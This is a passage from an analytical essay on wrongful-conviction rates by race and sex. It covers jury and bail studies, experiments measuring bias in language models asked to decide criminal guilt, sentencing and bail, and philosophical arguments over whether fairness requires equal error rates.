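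If innocent Black and white prisoners have the same chance of a DNA exoneration, the share of rape convictions that are mistaken is more than two and a half times as high for Black convicts as for white convicts. This difference would become statistically insignificant only if innocent Black prisoners had a chance of exoneration more than 50% higher than that of innocent white prisoners. Bjerk and Helland looked for signs of such an advantage by comparing how long exonerations took. Black men exonerated of rape had waited slightly longer than white men, although the difference could be due to chance.

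If innocent people convicted of murder had the same chance of exoneration regardless of race, the share of murder convictions that were mistaken would be roughly equal across races. The assumption of equal chances is less secure for murder, because DNA is more likely to clear someone of a murder that included rape than of a drive-by shooting, and the mix of murders may differ by race. Black people exonerated of murder had also waited over two years longer. If this means innocent Black prisoners were less likely to be exonerated at all, the share of mistaken murder convictions would be higher for Black convicts.

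Bjerk and Helland estimate the share of convictions that are mistaken, which they call the "wrongful conviction rate". When base rates differ, even a court with equal error rates has a racial gap in this share. For example, if 10% of white defendants and 22% of Black defendants were innocent, and both error rates were 10%, the share would be about 2.5 times as high for Black convicts. Police and prosecutors could create this gap by charging Black suspects on weaker evidence.

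### Selection by charging

*Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (2013) offers some evidence that race matters mainly at this earlier stage. It compares innocent people who were convicted with "near misses", innocent people who were indicted but not convicted. Racial effects appeared at similar rates in both sets of cases. The study concludes that these effects probably make an innocent suspect more likely to be indicted, but do not make an indicted suspect more likely to be convicted.

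This design comes closer to testing for equal wrongful conviction rates than a study of exonerations alone, because everyone in it is innocent. It could show whether race raises an innocent defendant's risk of conviction without measuring the risk itself, much as medical researchers can identify risk factors for a disease by comparing people who have it with people who do not. The comparison works only if the known cases are typical. If a Black defendant's near miss is less likely to come to light than a white defendant's, the study will overstate the risk for Black defendants.

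A jury could be biased even if reliable error rates were the same for Black and white defendants. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence. The prosecutors are also biased, and charge white people only when the evidence is strong but Black people even when it is weak. Many innocent Black people are therefore tried on weak evidence and acquitted even by this jury, which lowers the wrongful conviction rate for Black defendants. With the invented numbers below, the two groups' error rates are exactly equal.

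| | White defendants, strong evidence | Black defendants, strong evidence | Black defendants, weak evidence | All Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people tried | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Innocent people convicted | 20 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Guilty people tried | 400 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Guilty people convicted | 320 | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The court convicts 20% of innocent defendants and 80% of guilty defendants of each race, so its error rates are equal across races. But when the evidence is strong, an innocent Black defendant has a 36% risk of conviction, compared with 20% for an innocent white defendant. The prosecutors' bias hides the jury's bias and also does harm by putting 100 more innocent people on trial.

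The share of convictions that are mistaken would not reveal the jury's bias either. It is 9% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants, but an unbiased jury with the same error rates and base rates would produce the same gap. To detect the bias, a researcher would have to compare defendants against whom the evidence is equally strong. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that equal error rates are not sufficient for fairness. They propose a principle of causal equal protection, under which the question is whether a defendant's race or sex causes a higher risk of error.

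Careful prosecutors can also distort the comparison by dropping charges against innocent people. In the court described at the start, doing so for women raised their wrongful conviction rate without adding any convictions. Guilty pleas remove many more cases from the data. Jury trials produce only about 4% of American felony convictions, so a study of juries leaves out most of the people criminal courts convict.

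### Jurors' sex and the treatment of men and women

When chance decides which jury a defendant gets, researchers can study unequal treatment without knowing who is guilty. *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates* (Hoekstra and Street, 2021) takes this approach in two large Florida counties, Palm Beach and Hillsborough. The courts assign potential jurors to cases at random and number them at random. Lawyers can then object to some, and the first six who remain, in number order, form the jury. In a panel of 30, the person with the lowest number has a 38% chance of serving and the person with the highest has a 2% chance.

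Because lawyers influence who sits on each jury, Hoekstra and Street calculated the number of women to expect from the random order alone, rather than using the actual number. They then tested whether the gap in conviction rates between male and female defendants changed as the expected number rose. Their data cover 2,937 charges in 1,481 cases from 2014 to 2016, and 16% of the defendants were women.

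Having more jurors of the defendant's own sex made no clear difference to conviction rates, either for all charges combined or for driving, property and violent offences considered separately. For drug charges, however, one additional woman on the jury lowered the conviction rate for female defendants by 30 to 36 percentage points relative to the rate for male defendants, which hardly changed. The result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several types of crime, but the effect is very large and limited to one type, so finding it again in other counties would make it more convincing.

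Because juries are assigned at random, women who get different juries are, on average, equally likely to be guilty. A fall in their conviction rate is therefore a weighted average of the fall among guilty women and the fall among innocent women. If the overall rate falls by 30 points, the rate for at least one of these groups must fall by 30 points or more. An additional female juror must therefore substantially reduce wrongful convictions of women, substantially increase wrongful acquittals, or both.

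The data do not show whether the extra acquittals were of innocent or guilty women. If 80% of the women were guilty, though, the extra acquittals could not all be correct. Even if every innocent woman had been convicted before and none were afterward, the overall conviction rate would fall by only 20 points, so at least 10 of the 30 points would come from acquitting guilty women.

If men's error rates did not depend on the jury, men and women charged with drug offences could have equal error rates with at most one of these types of jury. A court might still have equal error rates on average, because chance can make some juries too harsh on women and others too lenient, but each defendant faces only one jury.

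In *A Jury of Her Peers*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2017) studied a much larger change, the arrival of the first women on English juries in 1921. They collected more than 3,000 cases heard between 1918 and 1926 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Every jury was all male before the reform. After 1921, more than 80% of juries included at least one woman, although men still held over 80% of the seats.

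The overall conviction rate did not change significantly, but the rates for some types of offence changed a lot. Convictions for sex offences rose by 16 percentage points, while convictions for property crimes fell by 10 points and for violent crimes by 13. Before the reform, juries had convicted equally often in violent cases with male and female victims, but afterwards the conviction rate was 20 points higher when the victim was a woman. Convictions of women also fell for a miscellaneous group of offences, at least a third of which were related to abortion, but this result was not always statistically significant.

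The study compares years before and after a reform, not randomly assigned juries, so something else could have changed at the same time. The types of crime tried did shift slightly in one of the two courtrooms, and Anwar and colleagues adjusted for this. They found no change in guilty pleas or sentence lengths that would suggest a different mix of cases. When juries stayed on from one trial to the next, lawyers had less opportunity to choose jurors to suit the case. In those juries, they again found that women jurors raised convictions for violence against women relative to violence against men.

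The gap by the victim's sex is a form of unequal treatment that can exist even when error rates are equal for male and female defendants. A court could convict innocent men and innocent women equally often, yet convict innocent defendants of either sex more often when the victim is a woman. The study does not show whether the new juries were more accurate than the old ones, because the additional convictions for sex offences may have been of guilty men, innocent men or both.

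### Why bail decisions are easier to check

When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, later events provide some of the missing information. A researcher can observe whether a released defendant is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done. If a court assigns judges at random, the researcher can estimate most of the remaining information by comparing a strict judge with a lenient one.

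Suppose each judge sees 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 95, and police arrest 19 of them for new crimes. Up to 5 of the detained defendants would also have been arrested if released, so releasing all 100 would lead to 19 to 24 arrests, and the other 76 to 81 defendants would avoid arrest. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 are arrested and 54 are not. Because her defendants are similar, she detained 22 to 27 of the 76 to 81 who would have avoided arrest, which gives a false positive rate of 29% to 33%. She released 6 of the 19 to 24 who would be arrested, which gives a false negative rate of 25% to 32%.

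Repeating the calculation separately for men and women, or for Black and white defendants, would show roughly whether the judge's error rates were equal across groups. New arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, as in the audits of risk tools, but researchers can at least count them. If a trial judge acquitted 95 of 100 defendants, researchers could not check those verdicts in the same way, because the defendants' later conduct would not show how many had committed the crimes they were tried for.

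## Tests of language models that decide guilt

Parliament has already provided for computers to convict people in England and Wales, but only people who plead guilty. Under the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, an adult accused of a minor offence that carries no prison sentence and that ministers list in regulations can plead guilty online, and a computer then enters the conviction and sets a fixed penalty. The government first proposed including travelling without a train or tram ticket and fishing without a licence. Because the program weighs no evidence, it can convict an innocent person only if that person pleads guilty.

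The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Courts may use these systems, subject to requirements such as human oversight. According to the act's preamble, people must make the final decision.

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text. In the experiments below, researchers gave them written descriptions of past cases or disputes and asked for a decision. None of the models decided a real case.

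### A tendency to convict

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that language models often convict innocent defendants. They blame the texts that the models learn from, because court judgments mostly describe the facts as the prosecution presented them and most cases in existing data sets end in conviction.

Measuring a wrongful conviction rate requires cases with innocent defendants. Earlier researchers created some by rewriting Chinese criminal cases. In one rewritten case, a man chokes his wife until she stops moving, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building, and then locks the door and leaves. Jeong and Lee argue that such implausible details reveal the answer, so a model can learn to look for them instead of reasoning about guilt.

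They therefore collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, of which 1,291 were convictions and 2,121 were acquittals. They found the acquittals by searching for legal phrases such as "lack of proof of crime". In 1,464 of them the court held that no offence had been established. In 431 the defendant's act was justified, for instance as self-defence, and in 226 the defendant could not be held responsible, for instance because of mental illness.

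A model trained on the rewritten cases did much worse on the real acquittals. It convicted 9% of innocent defendants in new rewritten cases, but 83% of the defendants whom Korean courts had acquitted. It also acquitted half of the people those courts had convicted, so it was more likely to convict someone the courts had acquitted than someone they had convicted. The change of country may partly explain this failure.

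### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee's remedy is to have one model play both a judge and a defence lawyer. The judge considers three questions in turn: whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether it was justified, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. For each, the judge gives a first answer, the lawyer argues for the defendant, and the judge decides again. The program acquits as soon as one answer favours the defendant.

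The table shows the results on the Korean cases for three small models. Without the lawyer, each model answered the same three questions.

| | Wrongful conviction rate, no lawyer | Wrongful conviction rate, with lawyer | Wrongful acquittal rate, no lawyer | Wrongful acquittal rate, with lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |

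The lawyer made Qwen and Gemma more lenient but Llama harsher. Qwen and Llama also became better at telling the guilty from the innocent. If Qwen with the lawyer also convicted a random share of the people it acquits, enough to return its wrongful conviction rate to the 84% it had without the lawyer, it would convict 94% of guilty defendants, up from 90%. Gemma's two results could lie on a single ROC curve, so the lawyer may only have raised its threshold for conviction.

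Qwen's accuracy on the Korean cases rose from 44% to 78%, but 62% of the defendants in this sample were innocent. In a court with 1,000 defendants, 800 of them guilty, the same error rates would give:

| | No lawyer | With lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted | 169 | 33 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 80 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 72% |
| Total loss, counting a wrongful conviction as 9 | 1,601 | 551 |

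The lawyer would slightly reduce this court's accuracy, but would greatly improve its results if a mistaken conviction counted as nine times as bad as a mistaken acquittal, which is the weighting behind the 90% standard of proof.

Jeong and Lee examined the 404 guilty defendants whom Qwen acquitted with the lawyer's help. In 370 of these cases, Qwen decided that no offence had been established. In about 68% of those 370, Qwen wrote that every element of the offence was present but still gave "no" as its final answer. Jeong and Lee report this check only for wrongful acquittals, so the same error may also have produced some correct acquittals.

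Cases of assault and bodily injury made up 171 of the wrongful acquittals. In these, the model typically gave too much weight to a claim of self-defence in a mutual fight. Another 104 involved fraud or embezzlement. In the fraud cases, the model tended to accept an unsupported denial that the defendant had meant to deceive anyone.

The wording of the lawyer's instructions also affects the wrongful conviction rate. When the instructions made the lawyer milder, Qwen's rate was 59%. Two commercial models improved less than Qwen did with the full procedure. The rate fell from 60% to 58% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 77% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the best current models would convict innocent people.

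Jeong and Lee do not report error rates by sex. A procedure that reduces wrongful convictions overall could narrow or widen the gap between men and women.

### Changing the defendant's sex in a case file

Researchers can test whether a model responds to a defendant's sex by giving it the same case twice, once with a man and once with a woman. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this method on 16 models. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 characteristics, including the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast online. These characteristics have 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. The researchers left out crimes for which a characteristic was legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation is in a bribery case.

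The main analysis measures the length of the prison sentence, so it does not show whether a defendant's sex affects the verdict. For each model, the researchers compared sentences across versions of the same case. The table converts their estimates into approximate percentages for the nine models listed with a statistically significant difference in sentence length between female and male defendants.

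| Model | Change in sentence for a woman |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11% longer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% longer |
| Mistral NeMo | 8% longer |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 7% longer |
| GLM 4 Flash | 6% longer |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 4% longer |
| GLM 4 | 3% shorter |
| Phi 4 | 3% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% shorter |

In Hu and colleagues' estimates, six of the nine models gave women longer sentences than men. This contradicts their statement that models influenced by the defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently, as human judges do. The direction of the effect differs even between two versions of Qwen, which come from the same developer, so a court could not assume that a result for one model applies to another.

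With so many labels, some effects would appear significant by chance, so the researchers compared the number of significant effects with the number that chance alone would produce. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main analysis had clearly more significant effects than that.

### Blame in everyday disputes

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts on everyday disputes rather than crimes. They used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female writer and male or female other party. Four other models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

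Swapping one person's sex changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of these changes, 64% to 73% favoured women, meaning that they cleared a female writer or blamed someone who was in conflict with a woman.

Some of the changes were probably random. When the researchers asked the same question five times, 1% to 10% of the answers differed from the model's most common one. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so the imbalance is better evidence of an effect than the total. Subtracting the changes that disadvantaged women from those that favoured them leaves a net effect of 2% to 5% of all comparisons.

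The other party's sex affected the judgment more than the writer's did. The writer's odds of blame (the chance of being blamed divided by the chance of being cleared) were 9% to 52% lower if the writer was a woman, but 2.7 to 9.2 times as high if the other party was a woman. The closest equivalent of the other party in a criminal case is the victim, whose sex also affected the verdicts of English juries in the 1920s. A test that changed only the defendant's sex would miss the larger effect of the other party's sex.

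Romantic disputes complicate the comparison, because changing one partner's sex also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, or the reverse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about other relationships. Making the other party female still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4 in all four models. The writer's sex had a statistically significant effect in three of the four.

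Sharma and colleagues also asked the models to rate the other party on a ten-point scale. The models rated women as slightly more harmed, more reasonable and more deserving of sympathy than men who had behaved identically, usually by less than half a point. These ratings may help explain the verdicts, but the study does not show that they caused them.

### Bail decisions with photographs

Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, tested whether four vision-language models, which process text and images together, would make different bail decisions when shown different faces. They paired the facts of 3,316 Indian bail cases with photographs of prisoners from Illinois. They presented every case with faces of White men, Black men, White women and Black women, and treated the Indian court's decision as the correct answer.

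The untrained models performed badly. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with the courts in 42% of cases. The published figures imply that it denied bail to about 86% of the people the courts had released and 89% of those they had detained, so its decisions were almost unrelated to the courts' decisions.

Basu and colleagues report the ratio between those two shares instead of separate error rates for each group. A ratio of 1 means that a denial is no evidence of what the court decided, and a lower ratio means that the model separates the two kinds of defendant better.

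| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Idefics3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT after training, with similar past cases | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although the results for men were generally slightly worse. The share of denials that contradicted the court was also similar across groups. For InternVL3.5 without additional training, it was 56% for White men, 55% for Black men and Black women, and 54% for White women. Additional training and access to similar past cases raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 48% to 76% without creating a gap between groups.

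Equal ratios do not guarantee equal error rates. If a model denied bail to 40% of the men whom courts had released and 80% of the men they had detained, its ratio for men would be 0.5. If it denied bail to 20% of the women whom courts had released and 40% of the women they had detained, its ratio for women would also be 0.5, but men would be twice as likely as women to be wrongly denied bail.

Because the same cases appear in every group, the base rates are identical, and equal error rates cannot conflict with predictive parity as they can in real courts. The test measures how a face affects the decision, but not how the model's errors would be distributed among real defendants, whose cases differ.

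### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

A swap test changes a defendant's sex and keeps the rest of the case the same. An error-rate test compares the men and women who actually come to court, whose cases also differ in other ways. In the earlier court with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the records contained a number *z*, such as a measure of earlier offences, that tended to be higher for men. The table compares two rules the court could apply to *z*.

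| | Convict everyone with *z* above 1.00 | Convict men above 1.38 and women above 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful conviction rate, men | 38% | 24% |
| Wrongful conviction rate, women | 16% | 24% |
| Wrongful acquittal rate, men | 5% | 10% |
| Wrongful acquittal rate, women | 16% | 10% |
| Verdicts that change when only sex is swapped | 0 of 2,000 | 277 of 2,000 |

The single threshold passes the swap test because the rule does not use sex. It fails the error-rate test because innocent men have higher values of *z* than innocent women. The separate thresholds equalise the error rates but fail the swap test, because anyone with a *z* between 0.69 and 1.38 would be convicted if female and acquitted if male.

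The two tests do not always conflict. In the version of the court where the evidence had the same distribution for both sexes, a single threshold of 0.69 passed both tests. A language model could in principle pass both too, but passing one is no evidence that it would pass the other.

A defendant's sex can also affect individual verdicts without changing the error rate. Suppose a model convicts 20 innocent women whom it would have acquitted as men, and acquits 20 other innocent women whom it would have convicted as men. Their sex changes 40 verdicts, but the wrongful conviction rate stays the same. Hu and colleagues give a similar example for sentencing. If the correct sentence is 150 months and a model gives men 100 months and women 200, it is equally inaccurate for both sexes but harsher on women.

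A swap test is practical because it can be run without knowing who is guilty, but for the same reason it cannot show which of two different verdicts is right. In the Reddit study, Llama-70B sometimes cleared a writer in conflict with a man but blamed the same writer when the other person was a woman. Forum users had blamed the writer in 44% of the posts where this happened, compared with 17% of the posts where the verdict stayed the same. If the users' verdicts are treated as correct, changing the man to a woman often corrected the model's verdict.

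A model could pass both tests and still be useless, like the contest entry that rated everyone low risk. When Jeong and Lee added their defence lawyer to the model trained on rewritten cases, the model acquitted more than 99% of both guilty and innocent defendants in one set of Chinese cases. A model that acquits almost everyone will rarely change its verdict after a swap.

### Past verdicts as the correct answers

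The error rates in the Korean and Indian studies measure how often a model's verdict differs from the court's. Because past verdicts serve as the truth, a court's mistakes count as correct answers. If a court convicted an innocent person and the model acquits that person, the result counts as a wrongful acquittal.

Spencer's estimates for American juries imply that, out of 1,000 verdicts, a model that made no mistakes would disagree with 70 of the 689 convictions and 101 of the 311 acquittals. Researchers who treated the juries' verdicts as the truth would report that this model had a wrongful acquittal rate of 10% and a wrongful conviction rate of 32%.

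The Korean acquittals may have a similar problem. A court that acquits for lack of proof has not found the defendant innocent, so some of the 2,121 people counted as innocent may have committed the crime. A model that convicts those people on weak evidence still makes a legal error, but the wrongful conviction rate used for equal error rates counts only convictions of people who did not commit the crime, so it would be lower than the reported figure.

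A model can also score well on accuracy measured this way by copying human bias. Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges tended to be influenced by more of the labels. They suggest that the models learn existing inequalities along with the rest of the judges' behaviour. If a court convicted innocent women more often than innocent men, a model that reproduced every verdict would have no recorded errors for either sex, and an auditor relying on those verdicts would conclude that its error rates were equal.

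## Arguments over whether fairness requires equal error rates

Whether a court owes defendants equal error rates is a moral question, and measuring the loss in accuracy cannot settle it. Philosophers mostly approach it through examples in which requiring equal error rates seems to give the right result or the wrong one.

### A right of innocent defendants

In 1992 the police in Minneapolis monitored the delivery of a package of opium to Neng and Lee Vue, two brothers of Hmong ancestry. At their trial an expert testified that 95% of the area's opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. On those figures, a Hmong resident was 297 times as likely as anyone else to traffic drugs. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) ask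 what is wrong with such evidence if the statistics are sound and the jury is not prejudiced. Their answer in effect defends half of the equal error rates rule.

Di Bello and O'Neil start from a right that few people dispute. The state must not expose innocent defendants to a risk of conviction that it could reasonably reduce. But reducing this risk also means acquitting more guilty people, which leads to more crime when they lack a college education, because they reoffend more often than guilty graduates. If this were defendants' only right, the state could therefore set a lower standard of proof for people without a degree, or try them before six jurors instead of twelve. Innocent people without a degree would still seem to have a complaint, even if the state cared about them as much as about graduates. Di Bello and O'Neil infer that innocent defendants also have a comparative right, which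 they call equal protection. No innocent defendant should face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants charged with comparably serious crimes.

Profile evidence, their term for a reliable correlation between a trait and a type of crime, violates this right. Someone with a burglary conviction is 125 times as likely as the average person to commit a burglary. If prosecutors can use that fact, innocent people with a record face an added risk of mistaken conviction that other innocent people do not. Better jurors would not remove this risk, because a jury that weighs the evidence correctly must count a defendant's record against them.

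In the worked example, the court convicts innocent men more than twice as often as innocent women under the most accurate rule, because that rule uses sex as profile evidence. A rule that ignored sex but relied on earlier offences would also violate the right.

One objection is that people without a degree might gain from a lower standard of proof for their group if they are also the main victims of crimes committed by its members. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that the state must justify the risk of mistaken conviction to people at the stage when they face it, and an innocent person already on trial no longer gains from the policy. Someone who judges a legal system by its effects over a person's whole life would not accept this reply.

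Di Bello and O'Neil are less confident that guilty defendants have a right to equal chances of escaping conviction. Their argument therefore supports equal wrongful conviction rates but allows wrongful acquittal rates to differ. In the earlier court with stronger evidence about women, this weaker requirement lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the full rule.

They also accept that the right can be outweighed. Evidence that graduates commit fewer crimes is unfair to innocent people without a degree, but excluding it would only raise innocent graduates' risk of mistaken conviction, so they think a court should probably admit the evidence. The same reasoning counts against convicting more innocent women merely to match the rate for men.

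Eyewitness testimony is a harder case for Di Bello and O'Neil's account. They allow it because a witness could wrongly identify anyone, but they acknowledge that witnesses make more mistakes about some groups. For example, witnesses are more likely to misidentify innocent people from high-crime areas, whom they see near crime scenes more often. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that rational jurors would give these identifications less weight, which would offset the higher risk.

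The offset does not always work, even if the court weighs every identification correctly. Suppose witnesses identify 80% of guilty defendants, 10% of innocent defendants from a low-crime area and 20% of innocent defendants from a high-crime area. An identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 8 in the low-crime area and by 4 in the high-crime area. If the other evidence puts everyone's odds at 3 to 1, an identification raises them to 24 to 1 in the low-crime area and 12 to 1 in the high-crime area. Both exceed the 9 to 1 that a 90% standard of proof requires, so innocent defendants from the high-crime area face twice the risk of conviction. If the other evidence puts the odds at 2 to 1, an identification raises them to 16 to 1 and 8 to 1, so only innocent defendants from the low-crime area risk conviction.

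### The ratio between the two errors

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks at the balance between the two kinds of error within each group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the criterion as an equal ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate across groups. The rationale is that a procedure should not be more cautious with one group than with another. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof.

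In the worked example, the court's most accurate rule gives both kinds of error the same weight for men and women. The ratio is still about 8 to 1 for men and 1 to 1 for women because their base rates differ. An unequal ratio therefore does not show that a court cares less about innocent men. It does show that the court convicts a larger share of innocent men than it acquits of guilty men, and an innocent man could object to that whatever the court's reasons. The ratio is more informative when two groups have similar base rates and evidence of similar quality.

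### Hedden's two rooms

Hedden uses an example about coins to argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and goes to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, even though its error rates can differ between the rooms.

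Di Bello and colleagues adapt the example to crime. Each person's score is their chance of being guilty, and the court convicts everyone with a score above 0.5.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | ten people at 0.9, ten at 0.1 | ten people at 0.6, ten at 0.4 |
| Guilty people | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Innocent people convicted | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
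| Share of mistaken convictions | 10% | 40% |

The gap in error rates exists because the people in the second room are harder to classify. The impossibility theorems do not explain it, since the base rates are equal. In Hedden's original version, the false positive rates are 3 in 10 and 4 in 10, and the algorithm violates ten proposed criteria, including predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups.

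The court could equalise both error rates in the table by randomly reversing three eighths of the verdicts in the first room. Accuracy there would fall from 90% to 60%, and nobody in the second room would be better off.

Critics reply that rooms are not social groups, because nobody suffers discrimination for being in a room and people enter these rooms at random. Hedden accepts these differences, and also that race and sex influence people's behavior and features. But he answers that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness.

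Random assignment matters more than this answer suggests. If 40 people are split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of getting exactly the division in the table is about 1 in 69 billion. Before the split, an innocent person's average risk of conviction is 25%, since the court convicts 5 of the 20 innocent people, and the risk is the same whichever room the person is sent to. Hedden's example therefore satisfies a rule that requires equal risks before the assignment, and refutes a rule that requires equal error rates in the two rooms afterwards.

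The example can be changed so that assignment is not random: the first room contains women, the second contains men, and the scores reflect the evidence that police have gathered. Innocent men are then four times as likely as innocent women to be convicted. If the evidence about men is less clear because police investigate their cases carelessly, innocent men have a strong complaint against the police, but a court would not remedy it by reversing correct verdicts on women. The reply about social groups therefore shows that an unequal rate can be a sign of an injustice missing from the original example, but not that the verdict rule itself is unfair.

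A defender of equal error rates can also reply that there is no hidden fact before the toss about how a coin will land, so the algorithm should be judged by whether it identifies which coins favour heads. By that standard it classifies everyone correctly, and both error rates are zero in both rooms. This version of the rule suits risk tools because it would not count their sound estimates as mistakes.

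It helps less in a trial, where the defendant is already either guilty or innocent. Chance enters through the procedure, for example when a witness misremembers or a laboratory mixes up two samples. Under the reformulated rule, the test would be whether innocent people in one group have a higher chance of conviction than innocent people in another, given how the procedure works. That can't be settled from the recorded error rates alone, because it depends on what causes the errors.

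Anyone who defends requiring equal error rates has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose a court tries 100 innocent people in each of four groups and convicts 10 white men, 30 Black men, 30 white women and 10 Black women. The wrongful conviction rate is 20% for each sex and 20% for each race, but it is three times as high for Black men as for Black women. Dividing people by both sex and race would reveal this gap, but in almost any court, some sufficiently artificial division will show a gap.

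### Grades and the wish to be in another group

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the example of a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections with the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
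|---|---|---|
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that being in his section made him four times as likely to suffer this error. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade there. Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint about the unequal rates, and the inequality is not in itself unfair.

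The argument depends on whether Filbert's paper would have been the same in section 1. On these figures, A papers in section 2 look like B papers four times as often as A papers in section 1 do. If that is a coincidence, Filbert's paper would have looked the same in either section, and Long is right. But if the instructor of section 2 taught a layout that the rubric penalises, Filbert would have written a different paper in section 1 and might have received an A, so he would have a reason to prefer section 1.

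Long's argument also does not justify using group membership as evidence in court. In the worked example, the most accurate rule convicts some men on evidence that would acquit a woman. An innocent man convicted this way has reason to wish the court had treated him as a woman. Long's main examples avoid this problem because the rubric makes no reference to the group, and neither does the stride length he uses elsewhere to predict height.

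Long suggests that requiring equal error rates seems so attractive because people confuse two situations. In the first, an organiser knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip but has to exclude 30 of them. A fair lottery gives each person the same chance of exclusion, 30 in 150, and so equalises the exclusion rate for men and women. In the second, a court does not know which defendants are innocent, so it cannot hold such a lottery among them. It can change the error rates only by changing how it treats people whose guilt is uncertain.

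Long also objects that the rule has implausible results when a positive prediction brings a benefit. Suppose a county gave money to people at high risk of rearrest. If Black defendants had the higher base rate, equalising false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them, and the county would refuse some of them money that it gave to white defendants with the same risk. A defender could answer that an undeserved benefit wrongs no one, so the rule should apply only to harmful errors. But a false negative here would be harmful, because it would deny someone the money, and equalising false negative rates would also require a higher threshold for Black defendants.

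On Long's view, unequal error rates can matter indirectly. If detaining many harmless people damages a community, each further mistaken detention there may do more harm, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining its members. This justification would rest on the harm, so it could apply to a group with any base rate.

### Age and religion

The philosopher Fabian Beigang's counterexample uses groups that do matter socially. In the version by Di Bello and colleagues, courts count youth as evidence of violent crime. Muslims are younger than Christians on average in one county and older in another. Suppose the courts convict 20% of innocent young defendants and 10% of innocent older ones. If 80% of the innocent Muslim defendants and 30% of the innocent Christian defendants in the first county are young, the wrongful conviction rate is 18% for Muslims and 13% for Christians. If the proportions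 are reversed in the second county, the rate there is 13% for Muslims and 18% for Christians.

If unequal error rates amount to bias, the same rule is biased against Muslims in one county and against Christians in the other. Di Bello and colleagues find this implausible, because religion has no influence on any verdict. A defender of equal error rates might accept the conclusion and say that a rule can disadvantage different groups in different places. But the gap in each county still comes from using age as evidence, which is unfair by Di Bello and O'Neil's standard. Excluding age would remove both the gap between the religions and the gap between young and old.

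### A comparison with hiring

Hedden and Long both argue that fairness requires some form of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not apply this standard to ordinary decisions. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. Among both men and women, a hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants.

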